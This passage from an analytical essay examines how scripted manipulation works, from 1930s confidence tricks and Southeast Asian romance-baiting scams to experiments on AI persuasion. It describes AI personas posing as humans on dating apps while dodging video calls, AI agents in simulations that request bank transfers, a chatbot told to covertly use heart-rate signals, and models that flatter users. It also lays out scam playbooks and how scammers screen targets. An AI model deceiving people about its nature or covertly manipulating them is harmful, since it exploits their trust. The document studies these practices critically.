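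The caller also has to sort the replies correctly. "I'd have to think about it" may be a complaint about the price or a polite refusal, and the script only helps once he has decided which. ELIZA sorted replies crudely, by keyword. A person can sort them with an ordinary understanding of language, so someone with little sales experience can use a script that a skilled salesman wrote.

### The big con

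The linguist David Maurer, who studied American confidence men through their slang, breaks their most profitable tricks into ten steps in *The Big Con* (1940). The con men find a well-off mark and investigate him, gain his confidence, and steer him to an accomplice, who shows him a dishonest way to make a lot of money. They let him make a substantial profit, work out exactly how much more he will invest, and send him home to get it. Then they take the money, get him out of the way quietly, and make sure the police do nothing.

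The two main con men are the "roper", who finds the mark and brings him in, and the "insideman", who takes over from there. In the mature form of the trick, they deceive the mark in a "big store", a fake betting club or broker's office where all the other customers are accomplices.

A fake office makes the conversation easier to script because the con men control nearly everything the mark sees. In an earlier version, the fight store of around 1900, the mark bet on a boxing match that he believed was fixed in his favour. In the sixth round the boxer he had backed collapsed with blood coming from his mouth, and a supposed doctor pronounced him dead. Prize fighting was illegal in most states, so everybody, including the mark, rushed to leave town before the police came. Timid and bold men would both see good reason to leave, so the con men hardly needed different endings for different marks.

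Con men also needed a mark who was willing to cheat somebody, which is the point of their maxim that you can't cheat an honest man. Con men and police officials told Maurer that about 90% of victims never complained, since a complaint meant admitting their own part in the scheme.

Maurer learned most of this from the con men, and he changed some names and details to protect people. His informants had reasons to believe that their victims deserved to be cheated, and to talk more about their successes than about marks who walked away. The book is therefore better evidence of how the trick was organised than of how often it worked.

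Even with a fixed order of steps and a stage set, the insideman had to improvise. *The American Confidence Man*, biblio-excerptise's page of notes on a later edition of the book, quotes Maurer's description of the big cons as "carefully rehearsed plays". The minor players could learn their lines, but they took their cues from the insideman, who had to be a "playwright extempore" as well as an actor. He might have to keep the mark under control for weeks, which Maurer thought took a superb knowledge of psychology.

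### Romance scams run from a playbook

In romance-baiting, fraudsters befriend or court a target by text message for weeks or months, then steer the target into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025 for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

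The researchers divide the scam into three stages. In the "hook", workers contact large numbers of people to find promising targets. In the "line", they build trust. In the "sinker", someone more senior gets the target to invest. The sequence is close to Maurer's. A fake trading website replaces the big store, and targets often get to withdraw some early profits, just as the mark did. The website needs no furniture or actors, and one trafficked worker had heard that a copy cost little more than $200. The old maxim does not apply, because the target doesn't have to be dishonest.

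In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the hook and the line. The remaining 13% handled the sinker, along with management, money laundering and technical work. The paper's abstract applies the 87% to scam labour in general, but the figure comes from this one division, which the researchers mapped using insiders' accounts and staffing data. The interviews support the broader pattern, since insiders said the first two stages always went to low-level workers.

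These workers follow detailed playbooks under strict quotas, and managers enforce discipline with threats and violence. One Malaysian survivor described mostly copying and pasting prepared dialogue, but also receiving a good deal of training, including lessons on giving the target "emotional value" and on the Enneagram, a popular scheme that sorts people into nine personality types. Another survivor had posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry, which most men wouldn't ask many questions about. This choice of job reduced the number of reactions that the script had to cover, as the staged death did in the fight store.

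Workers need a script all the more because each has so many conversations. In AP's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026), a trafficking survivor from southern India says he had four days to make each target fall in love and chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. If a shift lasts twelve hours, that leaves about seven minutes per person. Records he smuggled out show some 50,000 targets in a month, or about 1,700 a day, so the great majority presumably never got past the first message.

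### Dropping some targets and handing over others

Workers have to collect certain facts in the first few conversations. The Malaysian survivor listed the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decided whether to continue. Gressel and colleagues found that syndicates look for money and for signs that a person is easy to manipulate, such as loneliness or a lack of scepticism. They drop people who have little money, reply rarely, keep expressing doubts or don't form a bond. Herley argues that an implausible first message filters targets, but in these scams the filtering continues throughout the early conversation.

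Here too, the time saved can outweigh the loss of a few likely victims. In an invented example, 100 people reply, four of them would eventually invest, and a full relationship takes 40 hours of work. Pursuing everybody to the end would take 4,000 hours, or 1,000 for each investor. If the team spends the first hour with each person asking questions, and then continues with three of the four investors and only 12 of the others, the total drops to 685 hours, or about 230 for each investor.

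After that first hour, continuing is worthwhile for the scammer only while the expected payment exceeds the cost of the remaining work. A target who becomes doubtful in the first week is therefore worth less effort than one who becomes equally doubtful the day before investing.

Screening of this kind depends on truthful answers, and scam-baiters can pretend to be rich and lonely. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models a contest in which both sides use AI. Scammers automate the screening to separate baiters from real victims, and defenders improve their decoys to go undetected long enough to gather intelligence. This formal model describes each side's incentives but doesn't measure how often either succeeds.

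Once a worker has gained the target's trust, a senior operator takes over. All the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed described this handover. The last stage is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of work. The operator has to improvise, read the target's emotions closely and respond at once to resistance, while also managing the fake website and the movement of money. A playbook can include answers to common objections, but a target who is about to send her savings may hesitate for a reason it doesn't cover.

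The new operator also needs to know what the worker and the target have already said to each other. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), a report by C4ADS, a research group that studies illicit networks, examines software used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. One program combined conversations from 15 platforms, generated automated replies, kept track of targets and let one scammer pass a target to another. A second program measured emotional shifts in the targets' replies. C4ADS thinks managers probably used it to check whether workers were meeting their quotas. Nothing suggests that these measurements determined the next message, as a client's facial expressions can in cold reading.

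### An AI and a human follow the same plan

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could do the trust-building. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each over seven days. One partner was human and the other, unknown to the volunteers, was an AI. Both followed a seven-day plan based on scam playbooks and victims' chats, but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

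The AI agent used two language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each morning it started with a persona, the day's agenda, summaries of the previous days and the last 20 messages. Other parts of the program split its replies into short bursts, added typos and delayed its answers by a few minutes. If the volunteer went quiet, a language model judged whether another message would be welcome, and if so, the agent sent one.

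The 22 people who finished the study trusted the AI more than the human, based on an average of three questionnaires (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection. The AI also scored higher on reliability and online trust, but those differences were not statistically significant. 46% did what the AI asked with the app, compared with 18% for the human.

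Those percentages presumably represent ten people and four people. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many people agreed to both requests. An exact test gives p = 0.03 if the four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, and p = 0.18 if they were four different people. The human and the AI also recommended different apps, a puzzle app and a productivity app respectively, and used different pretexts, so some of the gap may come from which app people wanted.

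The result for trust is statistically stronger, but its cause is less clear. Participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI rather than the human. The AI was available all day and had a program that restarted stalled conversations, while the human partners were university staff who took part as one of their work duties. Participants praised the AI for listening and for being interested in everything they said. It may have understood them better or just paid them more attention. A human partner with no other duties might have closed much of the gap.

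The human partners had also received only six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues reason that real scammers, with months of practice and a desperate need to succeed, would do better. But a scam worker with seven minutes per target might well be less attentive than a university employee, so we can't tell from the trial whether an AI would outperform the people it would replace.

The volunteers came from a university community and its networks, and most had degrees. Ten of the 32 who began the main study withdrew for lack of time or interest. If some of them had lost interest in their partners, those who stayed were a more receptive group. All the volunteers had agreed to talk every day, so the trial can't show whether an AI could keep a stranger's attention. Installing a free app after a week is also a much smaller step than investing one's savings after two months.

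When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people who had voiced doubts during the week had nearly all accepted the AI's explanations. Some may also have kept suspicions to themselves, but the volunteers trusted the AI despite any doubts they had.

### How far automation had gone by 2026

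From late 2024 the researchers asked insiders about AI, and all 34 interviewed in that period said workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a target's messages and asked for a reply, or had it translate their own drafts or improve the style. Some syndicates were testing systems that let one worker run several conversations at once. Nobody described an AI that handled the whole trust-building stage alone, and insiders said forced labour was still cheaper than access to commercial models.

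Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that, by April 2026, had built more than 20 dating apps and was using Anthropic's model Claude to run many of the profiles. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people who had been led to expect humans. The personas followed a fixed sequence of conversational stages and deflected requests for photos or video calls. Software tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

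The studio also hired real people, about one for every three AI personas, to make live video calls and follow users on social media. A smaller AI model offered these workers three possible replies to each message, and they tapped one. AI ran most of the studio's conversations, unlike in the compounds, where people run them with help from AI.

The apps had no equivalent of the senior operator. Users had a message quota and bought coins to continue, so the conversation brought in money without anyone having to persuade them to make one large payment. Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages from the personas, an average of at most about 94 per user. This is good evidence that AI can keep many conversations going, but weaker evidence that it can persuade someone to hand over their savings.

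Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, tested whether AI agents could carry out an entire romance scam in a simulated online environment. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), they ran 190 trials with 19 models, and in 21 trials the agent emailed a request for a bank transfer with payment details. All 21 used open models, which anyone can download. Very small models weren't capable enough, and safety features stopped the leading commercial models. With medium-sized open models, a scam cost over 90% less than with human labour, which would remove the main obstacle that insiders had described. No real person received the requests, so the trials didn't measure whether anyone would pay.

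The finding about safety features seems to conflict with what happened on the dating apps, where Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation Anthropic sampled. The difference may be due to how much of the fraud the model could detect. In the simulation, the agent itself had to ask for the money. On the dating apps, the studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing companion, and the payments took place elsewhere in the app.

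Other reports show AI helping human fraudsters, with mixed success. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that one group used ChatGPT to write ads for a fake dating service and probably defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a different case in which many attempts failed. Some targets called it a scam or told the scammers to leave them alone, though other conversations mentioned payments of thousands of dollars.

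### Where the knowledge lies

A trafficked worker on his first day may know nothing about the target and very little about persuasion. If he succeeds anyway, it is because the knowledge he lacks is elsewhere in the operation.

| Part of the operation | What it supplies | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Playbook | Order of stages, personas, answers to common objections | Implicit model of people in general |
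| Worker or language model | Interpretation of each reply and a suitable answer | Understanding of language, used with live feedback |
| List of facts and chat history | The target's job, family, routine and doubts | Simple explicit model of one person |
| Senior operator | Improvised responses to unexpected resistance | Judgement about one person, based on experience |

Whoever wrote the playbook had to know, for instance, what lonely people like to hear and which objections come up most often. Senior staff refine the scripts, so the playbook can also improve with experience from many targets, even if the workers who use it come and go.

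Workers first use the list of facts to screen people, but it remains useful once a target has passed. If it includes a divorce and a free hour after nine in the evening, a worker knows when to write and what to be sympathetic about. As the chat history accumulates, it also becomes a model of the target that workers can consult by rereading it before they reply, even if nobody set out to build a psychological profile.

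When a language model replaces the worker, the manipulator therefore still has a model of people. The language model has learned a great deal about how people talk and react from its training text, and the syndicate adds the playbook and the history. Neither the worker nor the language model needs to know the whole plan. Most messages in the early stages are harmless in themselves, and the manipulation lies in their order and in what somebody intends to do with the trust. Gressel and colleagues ran three content filters on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations, and none of the filters correctly detected any of them, although one flagged 97.6% of conversations about tax scams.

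It is less clear how much the record of the individual adds. During the seven-day trial, the AI sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself a second time, and an apology for being forgetful was enough to repair the damage. These few slips suggest that people forgive gaps in a partner's memory as long as the partner remains warm and attentive, much as Hyman's clients forgave wrong guesses. Running the same agent without its daily summaries would measure what the record contributes, though such comparisons are easier to make with political messages than with a fake friendship.

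## Whether AI persuasion depends on adapting to the listener

A conversation can persuade someone better than a fixed message for at least three reasons. It usually contains more material, because each reply adds something. It holds the listener's attention, since she has to answer. The speaker can also fit each reply to what she has just said, as cold readers do. If the first two reasons explain most of the advantage, an AI system could persuade people just by talking at length.

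Suppose a voter opposes a new railway because of its cost. A leaflet about jobs and pollution doesn't address her objection, but a chatbot changes her mind. The chatbot may have responded to her concern about cost after she mentioned it. It may have gone through twelve arguments, one of which happened to be about cost. Or she may never have spent nine minutes thinking about the railway before. Her final opinion would be the same in each case, so an experiment has to be designed to tell these explanations apart.

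### Nine minutes of conversation against 200 words

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could stop after two turns and still receive their fee.

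Some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of conversing with it. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points compared with a control group, and its conversations moved them by 2.94 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved them by 6.9 points, and its conversations by 3.60 more. Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains from conversation as 41% and 52%, but the GPT-4o figures imply 48%. A message effect of 7.1 points would give 41%, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. Either way, a short message that couldn't respond to the reader had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

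Smaller studies have not found a clear advantage for conversation. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), a Hebrew-language experiment with 200 participants, fixed messages and live discussions both shifted opinions. With about 50 people in each of its four conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of three points. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between eight one-shot comparisons and four interactive ones. But it measured how models performed relative to human communicators, so if people also persuade better in conversation, conversation's advantage would cancel out.

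The comparison in the large experiments is convincing, but it doesn't isolate adaptation, because the conversations differed from the messages in length, in the time participants spent and in whether the model could respond. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested personalisation by giving some models information about the participant in advance, which added only 0.43 points to an average effect of 8.5. The models without this information could still adapt, since they read everything the participant typed. The 0.43 points therefore measure what advance information adds to a conversation, not the full effect of adaptation.

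A cleaner test would pair participants who start with the same opinion. One would have an ordinary conversation with the model, and the other would receive the replies it wrote to the first. Both would read the same messages and have to respond to them, but only the first would get answers to her own remarks.

Engagement also depends on the setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation in a survey moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, but a chatbot that covertly argued about universal basic income over eight weeks had only modest effects. The researchers consider one explanation to be that participants seldom had a persuasive conversation. Without the payment that survey participants receive, a manipulator has to find another way to get people to stay and discuss a subject.

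### What more facts contribute

Each model in the 2025 experiments followed one of eight sets of instructions. The basic version, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, moved opinions by 8.34 points. Instructions to provide facts and evidence raised this to 10.60, more than any other strategy. "Deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing, did worse than the basic version, as did "moral reframing", which ties the argument to the listener's values. Both depend on attention to the individual, so their weaker results count against the idea that AI persuades mainly by adapting. But the conversations had at most ten turns, and a model that spends several of them listening has fewer left for arguing.

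The researchers found that strategies with more checkable factual claims were more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per additional claim. At that rate, ten extra claims would be enough to explain GPT-4o's 2.94-point advantage in conversation. The average across all conditions was only 5.6 claims per conversation, so extra claims probably don't explain the whole gap, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 when told to use facts.

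Many of those claims were wrong. When this version of GPT-4o followed the information instructions, the share of its claims that fact-checking rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Models seem to run out of accurate claims as they make more of them. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, though, because explicitly telling another model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

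Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to separating the effects of content and adaptation. They found that AI moved opinions more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. In another condition, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed.

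This reduced its effect by 4.2 points, from about 14 to just under 10, and eliminated its lead over debaters who had since had extra coaching. The restricted AI had about as many turns as the unrestricted one (6.4 against 6.5), so it had about as many opportunities to respond to the listener. But it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Making fewer claims is the obvious explanation for the smaller effect, although short replies also leave less room to deal with an objection properly.

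Even so, the restricted AI kept around 70% of its effect with a third of the claims and under a fifth of the words per reply. Volume therefore explains the AI's advantage over people better than it explains why the AI was persuasive at all.

The human persuaders' results also suggest that attention to the listener helped less than one might expect. Most said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts, but their conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. Professional fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations moved opinions by 6.9 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people recruited online and 7.2 for the winners of an online persuasion tournament. Perhaps experience improves persuasion less than one would think, or perhaps the fundraisers had learned to read faces and voices, as cold readers do, and couldn't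 use that skill in a text chat.

Facts may be important only for changing opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by over 10 percentage points, but that the effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with the effects on behaviour. Participants who felt they had learned more changed their opinions more, but they were not noticeably more likely to act.

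### The same facts as an essay, a chat and a game

*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also separates content from format, by holding the facts constant. The study presented five arguments for recycling and five for public transport, each with one supporting fact, to 43 people as an essay, a conversation with a chatbot or a text-based adventure game. Software kept the chat and the game going until all five facts on the topic had come up.

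| | Essay | Chatbot | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the topic had become more important to them | 29% | 79% | 14% |
| Said their intention to act had increased | 29% | 29% | 21% |
| Average rating of engagement (out of 5) | 3.64 | 4.14 | 4.00 |
| Average rating of how much they learned (out of 5) | 4.07 | 4.29 | 3.30 |

The chatbot's advantage over the essay in perceived importance was statistically significant (p = 0.012), and neither additional facts nor engagement alone explains it well. Players found the game nearly as engaging as the chat, yet it changed fewer minds than the essay. One participant told the chatbot she wanted to hear something new, and it moved on to how much money commuters save. The game also responded to what players typed, but mostly by continuing its story.

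This fits the idea that relevant replies persuade. But with about 14 people per format, one or two different answers would shift these percentages considerably, and the chatbot could add any amount of other text to the five facts. Participants also judged their own change of mind afterwards, and such judgements can be wrong. Players of the game reported learning less than readers of the essay, but scored higher on a quiz the next day.

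### Choosing replies by their predicted effect

The 2025 political experiments included a method that used the listener's reactions more deliberately. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a "reward model", a version of GPT-4o, to predict from the conversation so far how much a reply would change the participant's belief. They trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations in which the change was known. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and the reward model selected the one with the largest predicted effect.

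The method combines learning across targets with live feedback. For models with freely available weights, it added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3. It raised a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models the average gain was only 0.63 points, possibly because their candidate replies differed so little. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no significant gain, so copying what had worked on other people was apparently less useful than judging what to say next in the current conversation.

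The added facts explain only a small part of the improvement. In the freely available models, the chosen replies contained 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point improvement. The rest must come from which claims the replies made or how they presented them.

It isn't clear whether the reward model gave higher scores to replies that suited the particular listener or to replies that would have worked on anybody. Deleting the participant's messages before the model scores the candidate replies would test this. If the replies it then selected were just as persuasive, the gain would come from patterns that hold for people in general. The reward model evidently contains information about how people respond, but whether that makes it a human model depends on how it uses that information.

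### A chatbot that monitors heart rate and pupils

Hyman advised cold readers to watch a client's pupils. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot roughly this ability. Their 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors, and each held four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the participant had chosen. In two of the conversations, the model received figures on how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, along with resting averages. It also received instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither the figures nor the instructions.

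Participants didn't know about the sensing during the first two conversations. They rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, participants ended closer to the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing, compared with 12 of 46 without. Sensing added 0.57 points of opinion movement on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). The same number of participants became more opposed in both conditions.

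Longer replies or conversations can't explain this effect, because replies were limited to two sentences and did not differ reliably in length, and the conversations with sensing were slightly shorter. But the chatbot asked questions less often with sensing, in 68% of its replies compared with 92% without. This is the opposite of what a cold reader does with an interested client, and it raises the possibility that people found a more assertive chatbot more persuasive, regardless of their pulse.

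The experiment can't rule that out, because the researchers switched the signals and the instructions on together. They had tried each separately in a preliminary test. Judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in nearly all the replies when the model had both, in 15% when it had only the instructions and in 3% when it had only the signals. The instructions alone would therefore probably not produce the same replies. But a model may adapt visibly to a signal that contains no useful information. The experiment lacked a control in which the chatbot had the same instructions but received somebody else's heartbeat. If that chatbot persuaded people equally well, it would mean the feedback wasn't adding to the persuasion.

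Before the third conversation, the experimenter told participants about the sensing. Their ratings of the chatbot fell, and the advantage from sensing shrank to a nonsignificant 0.33 points. The effect of sensing on their opinions did not clearly change, but the study was small and could have missed a change. One participant said she knew the chatbot was using her signals but couldn't tell what it was doing with them. Because disclosure always came halfway through, fatigue or familiarity could also explain the lower ratings.

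This is the most direct test so far of live feedback in AI persuasion. It gives some support to the view that feedback matters, but it included only 24 people and used an old model.

### When information about the person helps

Other experiments have found much larger benefits from personalisation than 0.43 points. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people each debated a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents were told the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

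With this personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% relative to an ordinary human opponent. Without it, the increase was 21.9% and not statistically significant. Personalisation itself therefore raised GPT-4's odds by about 49% (1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49), though the evidence for this effect is fairly weak (p = 0.04). The same information gave human opponents no detectable advantage.

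Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested advertisements tailored to personality. They had GPT-3 write pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one for extraverts and one for introverts. Participants preferred the version written for their personality on three of the four traits tested, with no effect for agreeableness. The preference persisted when participants knew that an AI had written the advertisements to appeal to different personalities.

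*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found something similar with ten real political advertisements from Facebook. The distance between a reader's openness to experience and the openness an advertisement seemed to appeal to helped predict how persuasive the reader judged the advertisement to be. The researchers calculated this distance as |z(reader) − z(advertisement)|, where z expresses each score relative to its own average.

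The result most favourable to the idea that adapting to the listener matters comes from a benchmark with simulated targets. In *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), ten language models try to influence clients in debates, counselling and everyday requests. Another language model plays each client from a written profile and also scores the conversation. In the debates, giving the persuader the client's profile raised its average score for persuasive effect by 18%. An inaccurate profile made little difference, so the gain came from correct information and not just from a longer prompt.

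But the profile determines how the simulated client behaves, so a persuader who has read it largely knows in advance how the client will respond. Real people's opinions are much harder to predict from a description. Han and colleagues compared simulated clients with the five people they were based on, over 50 conversations, and the scores for persuasive effect correlated at about 0.45. Another of their results may be more relevant to manipulation. When the persuader couldn't see the profile, adding a second program that inferred it from the conversation improved the results, so information drawn out of the client partly made up for the missing profile.

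| Study | What the AI knew | Comparison | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Opinion, reasons for it and, in some versions, nine other facts | Same AI without the information | 0.43 points on top of 8.5 |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Same AI without the facts | About 49% higher odds of agreement |
| Matz and colleagues | One personality trait | Advertisement for the opposite trait | Preference for the matching version on three traits of four |
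| Han and colleagues | Profile of a simulated client | Same AI without the profile | 18% higher score from an AI judge |

### Why the results disagree

Studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. An introvert who prefers an advertisement written for introverts may like it, or may just dislike the one written for extraverts. Comparing matched with mismatched messages counts both effects, so it exaggerates the benefit of matching over a good message written for everybody. Mismatches do make messages less persuasive, as the falsely personalised charity appeals showed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, even correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one of the two studies.

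Personalisation can help only if people respond differently to the same argument. Suppose half the population would move 10 points on hearing one argument for a policy and 8 on hearing another, and the other half would do the reverse. Sending everyone the same argument would move people 9 points on average, and choosing the better argument for each person would move them 10. If the figures were 18 and 0 instead, a single argument would still average 9 points, but personalisation would achieve 18. Hackenburg and colleagues take their small effect as evidence that political arguments are more like the first case.

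A persuader with enough room can also use both arguments. If each listener responds to the one that suits them better, everyone gets the full benefit without the persuader knowing who is who. A fortune teller does this when she mentions love, money and health in turn. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer this as one explanation for why making many claims is persuasive, since a longer list is more likely to include the argument a given person finds convincing.

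If so, knowledge about the listener should matter most when the persuader has little space, which roughly matches the evidence. Salvi's GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages, the advertisements were short, and Wei's chatbot could use only two sentences per reply. In the large political experiments, where personalisation had the least effect, the models could write far more. These studies differ in many other ways, so testing the explanation requires an experiment that varies both reply length and information about the listener.

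How much personal information helps the model also depends on what participants reveal in their own messages. In the political experiments, people explained their real views to the model, so a file containing those views was partly redundant. Salvi's participants argued for a side assigned at random, so their messages revealed little about their beliefs, and the six demographic facts were the best guide GPT-4 had.

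The kind of information an AI has about the listener probably matters too. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites an argument by Teeny and Matz that tailoring to a trait shouldn't help if the person gives that trait little weight. A retired nurse may give little weight to her age and sex when she thinks about hospital funding, but her years on a ward could well affect which arguments she accepts. An AI that knows only her age and sex would not have a very useful model of her.

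### Familiarity and flattery

An AI could also adapt to a listener over several days, or by agreeing with her. In *Tailored to you*, a study published in September 2026, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire, and a third started afresh each day. How close participants felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated contact than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect how much they disclosed and how receptive they were to advice. The study didn't test persuasion, but it suggests that a manipulator could build a good deal of familiarity without storing information about the listener. This fits the romance-scam experiment, in which volunteers forgave an AI that forgot their names.

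Flattery is a simple form of adaptation, because it requires only the listener's last remark. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested the role of flattery in spoken conversations about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Their 616 participants either talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes or, in a control group, recorded their own views. The model had instructions to maintain one position, the opposite position or none in particular, but no instructions to persuade.

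Opinions moved towards whichever position the model was assigned, and moved further when that was the feminist one. They also moved towards the feminist position when the model was assigned none. Nearly all the conversations contained what the researchers call social sycophancy, in which the model reinforced the user's view or disagreed so mildly that it hardly challenged them. Sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation, but those who received it did not change their opinions more.

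The evidence is too weak to conclude that flattery doesn't persuade. Almost every conversation was sycophantic, so there were very few others to compare them with, and the researchers did not assign sycophancy at random. Flattery might also help indirectly, by keeping someone in a conversation long enough for the arguments to work. A better test would have the model argue the same position with the same arguments in both a flattering and a blunt version.

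All of these models had already learned from human writing how people argue and what they find convincing. Removing the listener's profile or limiting replies to 50 words doesn't remove that general knowledge. To test whether a persuader also has to work out what a particular person believes, researchers need a task in which persuasion fails unless the persuader does so.

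## Persuasion tested apart from reasoning about the listener's mind

In the text-based game MindGames, a persuader can't reliably win without finding out what the target knows and wants. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used the game to compare OpenAI's model o3 with human persuaders. When o3 couldn't see what the target knew and valued, it nearly always failed to persuade a program that responded only to relevant facts, but it persuaded human targets at least as well as human persuaders did.

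### Predicting people and planning to change them

Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and other mental states. Psychologists usually test it by asking for a prediction. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, somebody moves it to a box without her seeing, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. But a child could answer correctly just by knowing that people look for things where they last saw them, without thinking about Sally's beliefs.

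Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) argue in *Planning with Theory of Mind* that changing what someone does can require more than predicting it. In their example, Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck and doesn't know that it has moved from the north car park to the south one. Suppose he uses the south door only on days when the truck is in the south car park, so that his choice of door is a good predictor of where he will eat. If his friend Grace persuades him to use the south door today, he will still walk out and turn north. To redirect him, she has to know that he is going north because he believes the truck is there. She can then change that belief, for instance by getting him to look out of a south window.

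Moore and colleagues call the first kind of understanding associative and the second causal. "Planning theory of mind" means using causal understanding to plan how to change someone's mind while interacting with them.

Ho and colleagues also describe influence by habit. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, and she enjoys his smile, she may use the phrase more often without thinking about his mind. The website program that keeps whichever design sells most works in much the same way.

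### Two facts to reveal and two to withhold

In MindGames, the persuader and the target discuss three proposals over eight turns. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI. The persuader wants the target to choose a particular proposal and knows all nine of these facts, while the target knows only five.

In the example below, the persuader wants proposal A and the target likes safety, speed and trust equally. The four facts the target doesn't know come from an example by Moore and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented.

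| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Target's score at the start | After the two right facts | With all nine facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 (unknown) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1 (unknown) | +1 (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 (unknown) | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target's score for a proposal p is

V(p) = Σ v<sub>i</sub> × u<sub>i</sub>(p),

where u<sub>i</sub>(p) is the proposal's effect on item i, and v<sub>i</sub> is +1 if the target likes that item, −1 if it dislikes it and 0 if it doesn't care. Unknown facts count as zero.

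The target initially prefers C. To win, the persuader must reveal that A increases speed and that C reduces safety, and must not mention B's effects on speed and trust. A persuader who reveals everything loses, because the target then chooses B. So every win leaves the target with a worse option than it would have chosen with all the facts, even if the persuader says nothing false.

Which facts help the persuader depends on what the target values as well as what it knows. If this target disliked speed, telling it that A increases speed would hurt the persuader's case. In one condition, the persuader's screen shows what the target knows and values. In the other, this information is hidden, and the persuader has to ask for it or infer it.

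In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the proposal with the highest score. It treated whatever the persuader told it as true and answered questions truthfully, but gave no information unless asked. Flattery and appeals to authority had no effect on it.

### How often random disclosure would win

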